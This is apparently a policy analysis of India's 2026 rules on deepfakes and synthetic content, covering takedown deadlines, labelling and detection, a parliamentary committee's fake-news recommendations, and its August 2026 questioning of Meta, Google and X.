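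Under MeitY's rules, a platform does not lose safe harbour for taking down content in line with them, even if it uses automated tools. Companies can therefore act against abuse without moderation making them legally responsible for everything they host. This also gives them more reason to remove a doubtful video, since keeping it up is now the riskier choice.

The threat of losing safe harbour is less effective against apps that create deepfakes, because many of them probably never had it. SFLC.in also objects that MeitY has blurred the meaning of "intermediary" by applying it to creation tools. A court may eventually agree, in which case the duties to label content and refuse unlawful requests would not apply to some of the tools where they matter most.

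### Enforcement so far

The best-known case began before the amendment, on 2 January 2026, when MeitY sent X a notice about its chatbot Grok, which users were asking to undress women in photographs. The ministry demanded that X report within 72 hours on the action it had taken, and warned that the company could lose safe harbour. Indian news reports on 11 January, citing government officials, said that X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. A few days later, X announced limits on Grok's ability to edit images to show real people in revealing clothes.

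The notice shows that MeitY could pressure a large company even under the older, more general duties. The effect of that pressure is hard to judge because X was also facing investigations and bans in several other countries over the same images. Under the present rules, the ministry could make a more specific complaint that X had failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful synthetic content.

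Courts have mostly acted for people whose faces have commercial value. Managing IP's *Regulating synthetically generated information* describes a "flurry" of cases in the Delhi and Bombay high courts over false endorsements, impersonation and merchandise. In September 2025, for example, the Delhi High Court protected the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan. These cases rely on *personality rights*, which let people control the commercial use of their name, image and voice. A court order is more useful than a single complaint because it can cover future copies as well as existing links, but the two-hour complaint matters more for people who cannot afford a high court case.

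MeitY does not appear to have published figures on how often platforms meet the new deadlines, how many declarations are false, or how many removals users successfully challenge. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) covers junior minister Jitin Prasada's description of the rules, then six months old, to the Lok Sabha on 6 August 2026. It lists duties, complaint channels and research projects, but no results. The committee could ask for these figures, since it is hard to judge the rules without them.

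### Do labels, metadata and detectors work?

Labels do not cancel the effect of a convincing video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), the psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even after a warning that it was fake. This supports MeitY's decision to ban deceptive depictions outright, since a label on a deepfake of the candidate withdrawing might not stop all the damage.

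Metadata fails because it is stored in the file, and a person who records the screen while a video plays creates a new file without it. Platforms can also delete metadata when they compress an upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms. The uploaded file contained embedded credentials that the platforms could have used to label it, but only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in the description.

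India's rules do not require a common format for identifiers, so if each company uses its own, one platform may be unable to read another's. Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos (2026), three staff members of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, criticise this gap in *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next*. They recommend an open standard such as C2PA, which attaches a digitally signed history of how a file was made and edited. The rules also forbid people to remove metadata but provide no way to check that it is true, so a forger could attach a false history to a real video.

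BSA, a trade association for software companies, told MeitY in March 2026 that metadata, watermarks and digital fingerprints can be layered. This is sensible because a watermark in the image itself may survive a screen recording that destroys the metadata. Open Source For You notes that many AI tools, especially open-source models, do not add provenance data. Officials have replied that companies need to add it only where this is "technically feasible". That addresses companies' fear of being required to do the impossible, but it also means that a video from a downloaded model may reach a platform without any provenance data for its software to detect.

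The platform then has to rely on a detector, which looks for traces of AI in the picture or sound. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake, the detectors scored about half as high as on older test sets for video, audio and images. Commercial systems did better but didn't match human forensic analysts. Both detectors and generators have improved since then. Alimardani and colleagues also report inconsistent results and many false alarms in WITNESS's own benchmark, though they campaign for provenance standards and so have an interest in that conclusion.

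Even a good deepfake detector makes many mistakes on a large platform. If users upload 10 million videos a day and 1% are deepfakes, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos would flag 90,000 fakes and 495,000 genuine videos a day. About five out of six flags would be wrong. Wrongly labelling a genuine video is embarrassing for the platform, but blocking it is worse because it silences someone.

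A detector also cannot determine whether an edit was honest. Alimardani and colleagues describe a blurry image of a real protest in Tehran that someone had sharpened with AI. Iran's government pointed to traces of AI in the image and dismissed it as a fabrication. India's exception for good-faith editing should protect a similar image, as long as the sharpening did not change its meaning. A moderator has to judge whether it did, because a detector can show only that AI was involved.

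### Is there enough time for review?

Several critics think the three-hour limit for removing content is too short. The Week's opinion article *From draft to notification* (2026) warns that it leaves platforms little time to consider context or get legal advice, so they will protect themselves by removing too much. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, said the deadlines "eliminate any meaningful human review", according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026).

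That claim is probably too strong for the largest companies, which employ moderators around the clock who can look at a nude image and act on it in minutes. But the three-hour limit applies to intermediaries of every size, and the claim is more convincing for a small forum whose only moderator is asleep when an order arrives at 2 am. CCIA adds that infrastructure providers often cannot see or control individual posts. A company that rents out servers, for example, may have to choose between taking a whole website offline and missing the deadline.

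The law allows limits on free speech only if they are proportionate. LiveLaw's *Three Hours To Comply* sets out the Supreme Court's four requirements: a legitimate aim, a rational connection to that aim, no less restrictive alternative and adequate safeguards. The two-hour limit for intimate images should pass fairly easily, because every hour an image stays online adds to the victim's harm, while a mistaken removal usually does the public little harm.

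The three-hour limit is harder to justify when it applies to all unlawful content. SCC Online lists defamation among the grounds for removal, and a moderator cannot establish in three hours whether an allegation of corruption is true. MeitY could have dealt with urgent harms less restrictively by keeping the short limit for sexual content, fraud and incitement to violence, and allowing more time for disputes over reputation.

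Officials can also order removals without going to a judge. Many orders go through Sahyog, a government portal that automatically sends removal notices to platforms. X argued in the Karnataka High Court that the government should instead use section 69A of the IT Act, which has its own procedure for blocking content. The court rejected the challenge in September 2025, and X said it would appeal. More officials are gaining a role in the system. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued a notification on 19 May 2026 setting out who could send removal notices on its behalf.

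The government replies that senior officials must give reasons for their orders. For the police, the official must be at least a deputy inspector general, and an officer of secretary rank is supposed to review the orders every month. These safeguards took effect on 15 November 2025, according to Digital India, a government website. They should discourage careless requests from junior officers. But the reviewer works for the same government, and a post about a protest may no longer matter by the time of the monthly review.

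A user whose genuine content a platform removes can turn to grievance officers and a central appeal forum, and an older rule requires large platforms to notify users when they remove content on their own initiative. Alimardani and colleagues overlook these provisions when they say that the rules offer such users no notice or appeal. Their underlying complaint is still sound, because a company can lose legal protection for keeping a fake online, while the rules set no penalty for wrongly removing a real video. The government could reduce this imbalance by requiring platforms to restore wrongly removed videos quickly, perhaps within 24 hours of a successful challenge, and to publish how often they do so.

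### Proposals to go further

The draft second amendment, which MeitY proposed on 30 March 2026 and revised on 21 April, would make safe harbour conditional on following the ministry's advisories. MeitY could then respond to a new kind of deepfake within days, but officials could also create duties without publishing a draft for comment. Critics already object to the February deadlines for that reason.

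The draft would also replace "prominent" labels with ones that stay "continuous and clearly visible" throughout a video. According to Mondaq's *Understanding MeitY's Emerging Framework for AI-Generated Content in India*, the label would have to be part of the content, so a caption or description would no longer be enough. People who start watching halfway through would still see the label, and it would remain in a screen recording. A film-maker who used AI for one short scene might reasonably object to labelling the whole film, so MeitY should say whether the label has to cover only the synthetic part.

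A third change would allow the government to extend its oversight of news publishers to users who post about the news, according to AZB & Partners. This oversight includes the power to block content in an emergency. Amnesty International (2026) notes that the existing rules define news broadly, including "noteworthy content" and analysis of recent political, economic or cultural events. A student who posts a video about a local election could therefore come under a system designed for news organisations, even if the video contains no AI. This part of the draft has little to do with deepfakes and would be better as a separate proposal.

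Some members of Parliament want a law specifically on deepfakes. In December 2025, Shrikant Shinde, a Lok Sabha member from the Shiv Sena party, introduced a bill that would require the consent of the person shown and set penalties. More private member's bills, which are introduced by members who are not ministers, followed in August 2026. Parliament has not passed a private member's bill since 1970, so none of these is likely to become law in its present form.

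The idea of consent could still influence the government's own AI law. A consent requirement would give the candidate in the fake video a direct claim against its maker, without having to fit the case into older laws on fraud or obscenity. It would also create a problem for satire and journalism, since few politicians would consent to a spoof. A workable law would need exceptions for both, and the February rules offer no model because they do not mention satire.

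## What has the committee said about AI-made fake news, and how did the government reply?

In September 2025 the committee asked the government to define fake news in law, hold platforms accountable for spreading it, prosecute people who produce it with AI, and study whether to license "AI content creators". The government's February 2026 rules require labels on realistic synthetic content, but they do not define fake news or require AI content creators to be licensed.

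The recommendations are in the 22nd report of the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, *Review of Mechanism to Curb Fake News*. Sources give different dates for the report because it went through several stages. The committee adopted it on 9 September 2025. Nishikant Dubey, the chair, signed it on 11 September, which PRS Legislative Research gives as the submission date, but the cover gives 4 October as the date it was presented to the Speaker. It reached Parliament on 2 December, when The Week (2025) reported it as tabled.

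The inquiry formally concerned the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting. Its outside witnesses included two media associations and five news companies, but no social media platform or AI company. When the committee asked MeitY for suggestions about platforms, MeitY replied only that the subject belonged to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting. Ashwini Vaishnaw headed both ministries at the time.

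### Defining fake news

No Indian statute defines fake news, and the witnesses disagreed about whether one should. The definitions they offered differed mainly on intent. A former chairman of the Press Council of India, the statutory body that hears complaints about newspapers, would apply the term to any report that is "wholly or partly false". The Editors Guild of India would require deliberate fabrication and an intent to mislead or harm.

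Suppose a newspaper reports that 12 people died in a bridge collapse, and the police later count nine. The story is fake news under the first definition because it is partly false, even if the reporter copied the number from a hospital bulletin. Under the second definition, it is an ordinary mistake. TV Today, a television company, proposed a stricter test, under which the item must also be capable of misleading a reasonable person and causing harm. The test excludes opinion and recognisable satire.

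The News Broadcasters and Digital Association (NBDA) thought nobody could define "fake news" precisely. It warned that a vague definition would invite "grave abuse and misuse", since people already use the term to discredit reporting they dislike.

The committee sided with those who wanted a definition. It asked the ministry to consult the media and then write one "in a subtle manner", while keeping a "delicate balance" with free speech and individual rights. It did not choose among the proposals or say whether an honest mistake should count, though the balance depends mostly on how honest mistakes are treated.

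### Platforms, fines and a regulator

Most of the committee's advice on platforms is in one sentence, which endorses transparent algorithms, stricter fines, penalties for repeat offenders and an independent regulator. The broadcasting ministry had described a cycle in which sensational stories hold people's attention, platforms therefore show them to more users, and publishers who earn money from that traffic produce more of them. The chief editor of the Indian Express added that one of the newspaper's stories might reach 400 people and another four million, and that it could not find out why.

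A transparency rule could help with that, but the committee did not say what platforms should disclose or to whom. The editor would learn little about a particular story from a public list of ranking factors. Giving independent researchers data on how far false posts spread would be more useful.

The committee noted that the NBDA's standards body can fine a member up to ₹2 lakh for a first violation, rising to 1% of annual turnover for a fourth, with a ceiling of ₹25 lakh. The committee wanted higher fines but named no amounts. The NBDA's president, Rajat Sharma, said that a channel the body punishes can resign and escape it, and a larger fine would not solve that problem. Of India's 919 permitted television channels, 543 belonged to no self-regulatory body, so the committee's request to bring all of them under such a body is probably more important than the size of the fine.

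The committee also asked the ministry to explore a central body that would judge cases across newspapers, television and the internet and recommend penalties. The body would include MeitY representatives, so it would not be fully independent of the government. It would also need far more capacity than the Press Council, which in 2024-25 received 898 complaints under its power to censure newspapers and decided 41.

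ThePrint's *Need to clearly define ‘fake news’, revisit IT Act’s ‘safe harbour’ clause* highlighted the committee's recommendation on safe harbour, the legal protection for platforms. The committee asked for "concrete solutions" but did not ask the government to abolish the protection. Among the committee's witnesses, Hindustan Times wanted to remove it, while Network18, another news company, warned that platforms would then censor more.

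### Where the licensing proposal came from

The idea of licences seems to have come from Sharma, a television presenter whose face fraudsters had used. He told the committee in November 2024 that AI-made videos showed him selling diabetes medicine and discussing a knee remedy with the film star Amitabh Bachchan. A doctor who also appeared in the fakes had told him that several people fell ill after taking the advertised medicines. Cyber experts Sharma hired traced most of the videos to Guatemala, with uploads from a third country. He said that if he reported 15 or 20 videos, two or three came down.

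Sharma asked for removal within six hours and for the "AI generator" to be licensed under strict conditions. Sanjay Pugalia of the broadcaster NDTV separately suggested registering online creators, much as India's securities regulator had required people who give investment advice on social media to register. In the report, the proposal became a study of "licensing requirements for AI content creators".

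That change of wording matters because it affects who would need a licence. A generator is a tool, and a few companies run the popular ones, so a licence could require them to add filters and keep records. But the February 2026 rules already impose similar duties on such services without a licence. A *creator* could be anyone with a phone. A history teacher who animates a battle for a class might have to apply, while the people in Guatemala would ignore the requirement.

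Licensing creators would also let officials decide in advance who may publish. After a satirist's popular spoof of a minister, an official could delay renewing the satirist's licence without having to prove that the spoof broke any law. Investment advisers can be tested on a relevant skill before they are registered, but there is no obvious equivalent for making a video. The proposal would also do little about the fraud that prompted it.

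### The replies on AI

The action-taken report followed in August 2026. The Week covered the replies on AI, which appear below with the other main recommendations. A dash means The Week reports no specific verdict from the committee.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Government's reply or action by August 2026 | Committee's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Study compulsory labels for AI-made content | MeitY described draft rules on labels and metadata; the final rules took effect in February | Welcomed the draft |
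| Identify and prosecute makers of AI fake news | MeitY replied that the law does not treat AI-made content differently when defining offences | – |
| Use AI to flag fake news, with human review | MeitY is supporting detection tools | Said the work would strengthen India's response |
| Study licences for AI content creators | No licence in the February rules | – |
| Define fake news | The February rules define synthetic content only | – |
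| Find solutions on safe harbour | The February rules added duties that platforms must meet to keep it | – |
| Transparent algorithms, higher fines, independent regulator | None in the February rules | – |

Labels are the committee's clearest success, though it deserves only part of the credit. MeitY published its draft on 22 October 2025, just 18 days after the Speaker received the report, so the ministry must have started work on it earlier.

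MeitY's answer on prosecution is weaker. It shows that a fraudster who uses AI can be guilty of an offence, which Sharma had not disputed. His problem was that the police could not find the people responsible. The committee had proposed a small task force on cross-border fake news, with members from the foreign, technology and broadcasting ministries. This would address his case more directly than a new offence.

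The committee was also generous about efforts to detect deepfakes. In August 2026 it praised a nine-member MeitY panel on deepfakes and projects to detect fake speech, images and video. But its 2025 report had already mentioned the panel and two such projects, so they were not new responses to its advice. By then it was more useful to ask whether the tools worked.

### Did the committee welcome a draft that was already law?

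According to The Week, the committee welcomed MeitY's "draft amendments", hoped they would soon become law and wanted them brought before Parliament as early as possible. By then, the rules on synthetic content had been in force for more than five months. The same week, IANS carried an official statement that the government had already enacted or strengthened its rules against deepfakes.

The committee appears to have meant the October 2025 draft, not the amendments MeitY proposed in March and April 2026. The draft it welcomed would introduce a legal definition of synthetically generated information, as the October 2025 draft did. The later amendments did not need to introduce one, because the February rules already contained it.

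Most likely, MeitY wrote its reply while the first draft was still open and nobody updated it. The Free Press Journal's *'Fake News Endangers Democracy,' Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Pushes For Strict Action* quotes similar language from the period. Vaishnaw thanked the committee for its report and told Parliament that consultations on a draft deepfake rule were under way. The committee had made the same mistake in its AI report in March 2026.

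Because the committee mistakenly reviewed the draft, it missed the most disputed part of the final rules, the three-hour and two-hour removal deadlines that MeitY added after the consultation. Its call to bring the amendments before Parliament was also misplaced, because MeitY can change the IT Rules without Parliament first passing a bill.

### Who may call news about the government false?

The Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's press office, has run a fact-check unit since 2019. People send it suspicious claims about the government, and it publishes corrections. Between April 2020 and April 2025 it received 163,597 queries, judged 53,155 of them relevant and, according to ThePrint, debunked 2,279 pieces of fake news. That is about 37 a month. Many people may have asked about the same claim, so the gap between queries and corrections does not show that the unit ignored queries.

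The broadcasting ministry acknowledged to the committee that the unit has no enforcement powers, according to Storyboard18's *MIB flags digital gaps in combating fake news*. In 2025, the committee asked the ministry to explore giving the unit a basis in statute.

In 2023 the government amended the IT Rules so that it could appoint a second, stronger unit to identify "fake or misleading" content about its own business, but this unit is not operating. A platform that kept such content online would have risked losing its safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged the amendment, and the Bombay High Court struck it down in 2024, partly because its terms were too vague. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend that ruling while it considers the government's appeal, The Wire reports.

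One week later, the committee recommended strengthening the PIB unit. It wanted AI tools to monitor misinformation in real time, more staff for regional languages, better coordination with platforms to speed up removal, measurable targets and quarterly transparency reports. This did not defy the court, because the two units are legally separate. But ThePrint's *Nishikant-led House panel flags ‘regulatory gaps’ in online media & OTT* notes that officials already refer content the PIB unit flags to platforms for action under the IT Rules. The more reliably platforms remove what the unit flags, the closer it comes to having the power that the court rejected.

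The committee's main example was Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against Pakistan in May 2025. The ministry told the committee that the unit had worked round the clock against edited videos and propaganda, and that about 1,400 web addresses had been blocked. ThePrint says the unit did the blocking itself, but the unit has no enforcement powers. It more probably identified the material, and officials used other powers to block it.

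Fast action is easiest to defend in a military crisis, when a fabricated video of an attack could cause panic within minutes. But readers cannot tell from the total of 1,400 how many addresses led to fabricated videos and how many to accurate reports that embarrassed the government. The president of the Editors Guild had already told the committee that the blocking power was "opaque". Quarterly reports would help if they listed the legal power used for each removal, the reason for it and the result of any appeal.

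The government has meanwhile expanded a milder approach. After a backlash over a leaked medical entrance exam, it told ministries in July 2026 to post factual rebuttals within two hours of a misleading post, according to Singh (2026), in *Secretaries told to check fake news in two hours*. Senjo (2026), in *Govt forms quick response teams to combat fake news on social media*, reports that ministries then began forming quick response teams to work with the fact-check units. Two hours is a short time to establish the facts about a leak, but a mistaken rebuttal does less damage than a mistaken removal because the original post stays up and readers can compare the two.

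### Would a legal definition threaten free speech?

The ministry argues that it cannot write penalties for fake news without defining it. A clear definition from Parliament could also remove some of the vagueness that troubled the Bombay High Court, but it would not settle who decides what is fake. The ministry suggested to the committee that fake news falls into two categories, one about the government and one about everything else. The PIB unit would check the first, so the government would judge claims against itself.

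At the May 2025 hearing, members discussed a strong law against fake news that journalists run "without facts and just based on source". A broad law could threaten accurate reporting that relies on anonymous sources. Suppose a newspaper cites two unnamed officials to report that a minister overruled a safety warning about a dam, and the minister denies it. The story may be true, but the editor cannot prove it without exposing the officials, so a broad law would favour the minister. The committee also suggested cancelling the accreditation of journalists guilty of spreading fake news, so the reporter could lose access to the ministry as well.

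The committee adopted its report unanimously, but its chair's first public use of it was political, which adds to the worry. Deccan Chronicle reports that the day after the adoption, Dubey posted a screenshot of an apparently incorrect news item critical of the ruling alliance, to which he belongs, and cited the committee's proposals for punishment and bans.

A narrower law could avoid much of this. The committee recommended learning from France's law on election misinformation but did not describe it. That law, passed in 2018, lets a judge order the removal of false claims in the three months before a national election, but only if someone has spread them deliberately, on a large scale and by artificial or automated means. The judge has 48 hours to decide. India's February rules on synthetic media are also narrower than a general ban on falsehood. They do not cover fake articles, but prosecutors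 could use section 353 of the criminal code, which punishes spreading certain false statements.

On National Press Day in November 2024, Vaishnaw called for India to revisit safe harbour, and the committee asked the ministry what it would do about his suggestion. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reports that on National Press Day in 2026 he again called for digital platforms to be accountable, this time for misinformation, deepfakes and content that harms children.

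## What has the committee asked of Google, Meta and X?

At a sitting on 3 August 2026, the committee asked the companies how they deal with fraud, child abuse material and deepfakes. It also asked Meta, which owns Facebook, why Facebook had hidden a video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi for several hours. The companies had ten days to answer outstanding questions in writing, but neither they nor the committee seems to have published the replies. The committee's term ended in September, apparently without a report on the subject, and the new committee listed social media regulation again in October.

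### What led to the sitting

On 23 July, Modi posted a selfie video promising tougher action against exam-paper leaks. Students had been protesting in Delhi over irregularities in NEET-UG, the national entrance exam for medical courses. The Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical campaign, led the protests and used Instagram to bring people onto the streets. The protests ended on 25 July, after 36 days, when the education minister resigned.

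Three days later, the video disappeared from Facebook in India. The Quint's *Modi Video Row* reports that it was unavailable for roughly five hours, from about 12:30 a.m. to 5 a.m. Meta said it had removed the video in error and blamed a technical fault.

The committee issued its notice to the companies the same day. CyberPeace's *From Posts to Plumbing* (2026) treats the removal as the immediate cause of the hearing. But Telangana Today's *Parliamentary panel summons Meta, Google, X, Snapchat over social media regulation* (2026), a PTI report from that evening, links the notice to the protests and does not mention the video. In a post on X, the committee's chair, Dubey, asked how the companies would protect the privacy of women, children, farmers and labourers, and how they ensured "the government's public order". The protests and the video probably both played a part.

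In late July, Delhi Police also told several platforms to take down abusive remarks about Modi that users had allegedly posted during the protests, according to Open Magazine's *Parliamentary Panel to Meet Tech Giants on Platform Regulation* (2026).

The committee had already met most of these companies in October 2023, when, according to Agrawal (2023), it "amicably discussed" advertising, election misinformation, promotion algorithms and parental control with Google, Facebook, X, Snap and three Indian platforms. The 2026 sitting covered many of the same topics but was far less amicable.

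### Who appeared, and who told the press

The witness list included representatives of Meta, Google, YouTube, X and Snapchat. Deccan Chronicle's *Google, Meta Representatives Appear Before Parliamentary IT Panel* (2026) also names the home secretary, Govind Mohan, and MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan. Press reports mention no fraud victims, independent researchers or civil society groups among the witnesses.

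Since committees sit in private, most details come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. *Panel turns heat on big tech* (Singh, 2026) gives the longest list of questions. It also reports that the committee said its proceedings would stay confidential, but Dubey spoke to reporters that day. His remarks, and a letter that the committee's staff sent to MeitY two days later, are the strongest evidence of what the committee wanted. Press accounts broadly agree on the questions but contain little about the answers.

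### Fraud and the monthly reports

India recorded about 28.15 lakh (2.8 million) cybercrime complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly ₹22,495 crore, or about ₹80,000 per complaint. Singh said investment fraud accounted for more than 75% of the losses, although the amount given, ₹16,800 crore, is slightly less than 75%.

Large platforms must publish a compliance report every month, and Dubey asked why these reports have no separate category for fraud. One platform, which Singh does not name, had banned more than 72 lakh (7.2 million) Indian accounts in a month without giving reasons. Another, also unnamed, had filed 92% of its users' complaints under "Other".

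Suppose a woman sees an Instagram advertisement in which a deepfaked minister recommends a trading app. She joins a WhatsApp group, installs the app from an online store and loses ₹80,000. Instagram might count her complaint under "Other", WhatsApp might count the fraudster among its banned accounts, and the store might record only that it removed an app. A reader of all three reports couldn't tell that they described the same fraud, or any fraud at all. The uniform reporting standards the committee has called for would help if they covered fraud.

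Police data from Hyderabad link 2,367 cybercrime cases between 2024 and mid-2026 to Meta's platforms. Almost 90% involved WhatsApp, and nearly two-thirds concerned fake investment schemes. Fraudsters may use WhatsApp simply because their victims do, so these figures are hard to interpret without comparable ones for other companies. They also suggest that better checks on Instagram advertisements would solve only part of the problem.

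The committee put several practical questions to the platforms:

- Should complaints to the national cybercrime portal go straight to platforms?
- How quickly can a platform respond to a scam advertisement?
- Should a platform refuse to promote a trading app that fails a check with SEBI, the securities regulator?
- How does it block advertisers who offend repeatedly?
- Why doesn't it publish figures on how much fraud it detects?

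The SEBI check is probably the most useful idea, because it could stop an advertisement before anyone loses money. A fraudster could still use a registered broker's name, so the platform would also have to confirm that the broker had placed the advertisement.

### Advertisements for abuse material, and AI-made content

The committee also raised a BBC Eye investigation, which alleged that Instagram had carried paid advertisements leading to child sexual abuse material. Members asked how the advertisements had passed Meta's checks, how many Meta had found in India and worldwide, and whom it had disciplined. They also asked whether the Home Ministry or its cybercrime centre had noticed the advertisements before the BBC did.

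The committee cited section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, according to Singh, who describes it as removing safe harbour when someone uses a platform's systems for an unlawful act. But The Pioneer's *PM's video removed from FB* (2026) explains that the platform must also have "actual knowledge" of the material and fail to remove it quickly. Meta has less excuse for an advertisement, which it reviews and takes money for, than for an ordinary post. Even so, a careless review does not by itself prove that Meta knew what the advertisement led to.

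On AI, Dubey asked about visible labels and protection against deepfake investment scams. He also asked whether people who see a false claim are shown the official fact-check, and whether platforms would let outsiders audit their AI moderation. MeitY's February rules already cover labels and removal deadlines, but Singh notes that users still have no special way to report deceptive AI content.

The question about audits may matter most in the long run. An auditor could upload 1,000 known deepfakes and 1,000 genuine videos in several Indian languages, then publish how many of each the platform blocked. This would measure how often the platform misses deepfakes and how often it blocks genuine videos, without requiring Meta to hand over its source code.

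### What the companies answered

Meta officials told the committee that they regretted removing Modi's video and were ready to apologise, according to people quoted in The New Indian Express's *Meta grilled by parliamentary panel over PM Modi post glitch, algorithmic bias* (2026). A ruling party member replied that an apology was not enough and called for legal action.

Meta had already told the government that, from around 28 July, decisions about posts by the prime minister and other important accounts would go through several levels of review by senior staff, as Singh (2026) reports in *Meta ready to apologise for brief restriction of PM Modi's Facebook post*. This remedy does not answer Dubey's best point at the sitting, that ordinary users must be even less safe from mistakes if the prime minister's post can disappear, because the extra checks do not cover their posts.

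Executives from X and YouTube also answered questions, according to ANI's *Panel Grills Meta Over PM's Post Removal, Cyber Fraud, AI Misuse* (2026), which does not report their answers. CyberPeace describes part of a written submission in which WhatsApp told the committee it could not detect and label AI-made content in encrypted chats, because nobody outside a chat can see what is in it. CyberPeace gives no date, so this may not be one of the replies the committee requested in August. WhatsApp's servers cannot inspect the messages, but the app on the recipient's phone could still display a label that an AI tool had embedded in the file, if the label survived.

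### The demand for an apology

On 5 August, The Pioneer reported on the letter to MeitY, signed by a director of the Lok Sabha Secretariat. The committee wanted an "unqualified apology" from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, within three days. Otherwise, the director wrote, Meta's protection under section 79 "may be withdrawn" and the government could act against Zuckerberg "as a Publisher". The committee also wanted action against the head of Google India, whom Hyderabad police had named as a co-accused after investors lost more than ₹48 lakh through fraudulent apps.

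Dubey told reporters that without an apology there would be a "flood of FIRs", the first information reports that Indian police use to open criminal cases. But the committee could only recommend this, and section 79 does not make safe harbour depend on an apology. The threat was therefore legally weak, though Meta had good commercial reasons to take it seriously.

It is unclear exactly what Zuckerberg said. Open Magazine's *Meta Under Fire* (2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that Zuckerberg had "sent his apologies" for abuse material, deepfakes and errors in running the platform. The apology on record came from Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who said he had apologised to the minister for restricting Modi's post. ANI's *Meta Apology Victory for India's Laws* (2026) reports that Dubey called Zuckerberg's apology a "victory" for India's laws, Constitution and Parliament.

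IANS's *‘Cannot be dismissed as technical error’* (2026) reports that the committee had also asked Meta for the complete audit trail, from the first report against the video to its restoration. It would be more useful than an apology, but Meta does not appear to have published the trail.

### Are recommendations a publisher's choice?

After the sitting, Dubey accused the platforms of favouring street movements over established parties. He said four parties, including his own, had a combined "algorithm" of about 23 million, while a group that was neither a registered party nor an NGO had 27 million. He seems to have meant followers.

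Follower counts are poor evidence of bias, because a protest that dominates the news for five weeks will attract followers even if Instagram does not favour it. A better test would be to compare how often Instagram recommended each group's posts to people who did not follow it. Meta has those figures, and the committee could ask for them.

Government officials have drawn a broader legal conclusion, telling Meta that it might not be an intermediary at all because its algorithms choose who receives content. In NDTV's *Meta's Indian Dilemma*, Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, replies that section 79 refers to a person's choice of recipient, not to automated ranking. Gupta argues that under the government's reading, search engines and even spam filters would lose protection. Gupta also points out that Indian law has no "publisher" category for platforms, which undermines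 the committee's letter.

Jyoti Panday, an independent researcher, takes the middle position that a platform could lose immunity when its algorithm actively promotes *illegal* content. This seems a better basis for a rule because it would cover a platform that kept recommending a scam after learning it was one, without making the platform responsible for every post it ranks. The officials accepted that courts would have to settle the question.

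### What SFLC.in wanted members to ask

SFLC.in sent the committee questions about automated moderation, copyright claims, the safety of women and minors, and *shadow banning*, in which a platform makes someone's posts harder to find without telling them. It also asked how platforms had handled posts about protests and whether they had helped anyone use facial recognition on the protesters.

Dubey's questions overlap with SFLC.in's concerns. According to IANS, the committee asked Meta about unexplained removals and reduced visibility, which is close to what SFLC.in means by shadow banning. But the committee raised the problem on behalf of "pro-India and pro-government pages", while SFLC.in was also concerned about people protesting against the government. Requiring platforms to tell every user when and why a post is restricted would deal with both complaints.

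Dubey and SFLC.in differ most on the government's role. Dubey asked whether platforms obeyed the government and whether the government needed stronger laws, and he wanted safeguards for official messages. SFLC.in asked for transparency about takedown decisions and raised the issue of possible surveillance of protesters. The press accounts do not show whether any committee member put SFLC.in's questions to the companies.

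### Too little removal, and too much

The new inquiry therefore begins with two sets of complaints. The first is that platforms leave dangerous material online. According to ThePrint's *‘Message has gone home’* (2026), MeitY officials said in mid-August that Meta had taken "some action" on child abuse material, but Meta had told them it could not control all the unlawful content on its services.

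The second is that platforms remove too much, sometimes because the government tells them to. In *India* (2026), the press freedom group RSF asked Instagram to restore a video report about land earmarked for a data centre, which was removed on government orders. RSF objected that nobody had justified the removal or given the journalists a chance to challenge it. RSF also cites an April report in The Hindu that India was one of a few countries where Facebook and Instagram automatically restrict content at scale to comply with local law.

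That detail may help explain what happened to Modi's video. Singh reports that users in India saw a notice saying the post was unavailable because of a legal request. Meta's system for applying Indian legal restrictions may have blocked the post by mistake. If so, the error came from the kind of fast, automatic compliance that the government has been demanding. Meta has not confirmed this, and the notice could have been wrong, which is another reason to want the audit trail.

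The government's demands are also hard to meet together. NDTV reports that officials want unlawful content removed within three hours, but they also want reviewers who understand Indian languages and politics, with at least two people checking cases that involve prominent figures. A company can do both for a few hundred accounts, but it would struggle to do so for every disputed post in a country with a billion internet users and would probably rely on software for the rest.

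The committee could reduce the conflict by treating paid advertisements and political posts differently. Platforms can be strict with advertisements, since delaying a genuine one for a day does the advertiser little harm and blocking a scam may protect someone's savings. Political posts need more caution. In one Hyderabad case, people familiar with the matter said that most of the flagged material was removed but posts that might be satire stayed up. A good rule should make roughly that distinction, but in this case Meta made it and users had no say.

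### Age limits for children

Child safety came up at the August sitting, but press accounts do not mention age limits. In March 2026, the committee had asked the government to explore age limits, without naming an age. Since then, ministers, officials and judges have discussed two ages and several kinds of restriction.

India has no national ban on social media for children. Most platforms require users to be at least 13 but largely rely on the age users give, according to Outlook Business' *Karnataka First Indian State to Ban Social Media for Under-16* (2026). The 2023 data protection law requires companies to get verifiable parental consent before processing a child's data, but this requirement is not yet fully in force.

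In February 2026, the central government was considering partial limits on social media for under-16s rather than a complete ban, Kerala Kaumudi reported in *After Australia and France, India weighs social media ban for Under-16s* (2026). In March, the chief minister of Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, announced a ban for under-16s but gave no starting date, according to Geo News' *India's tech state Karnataka bans social media for children under 16*.

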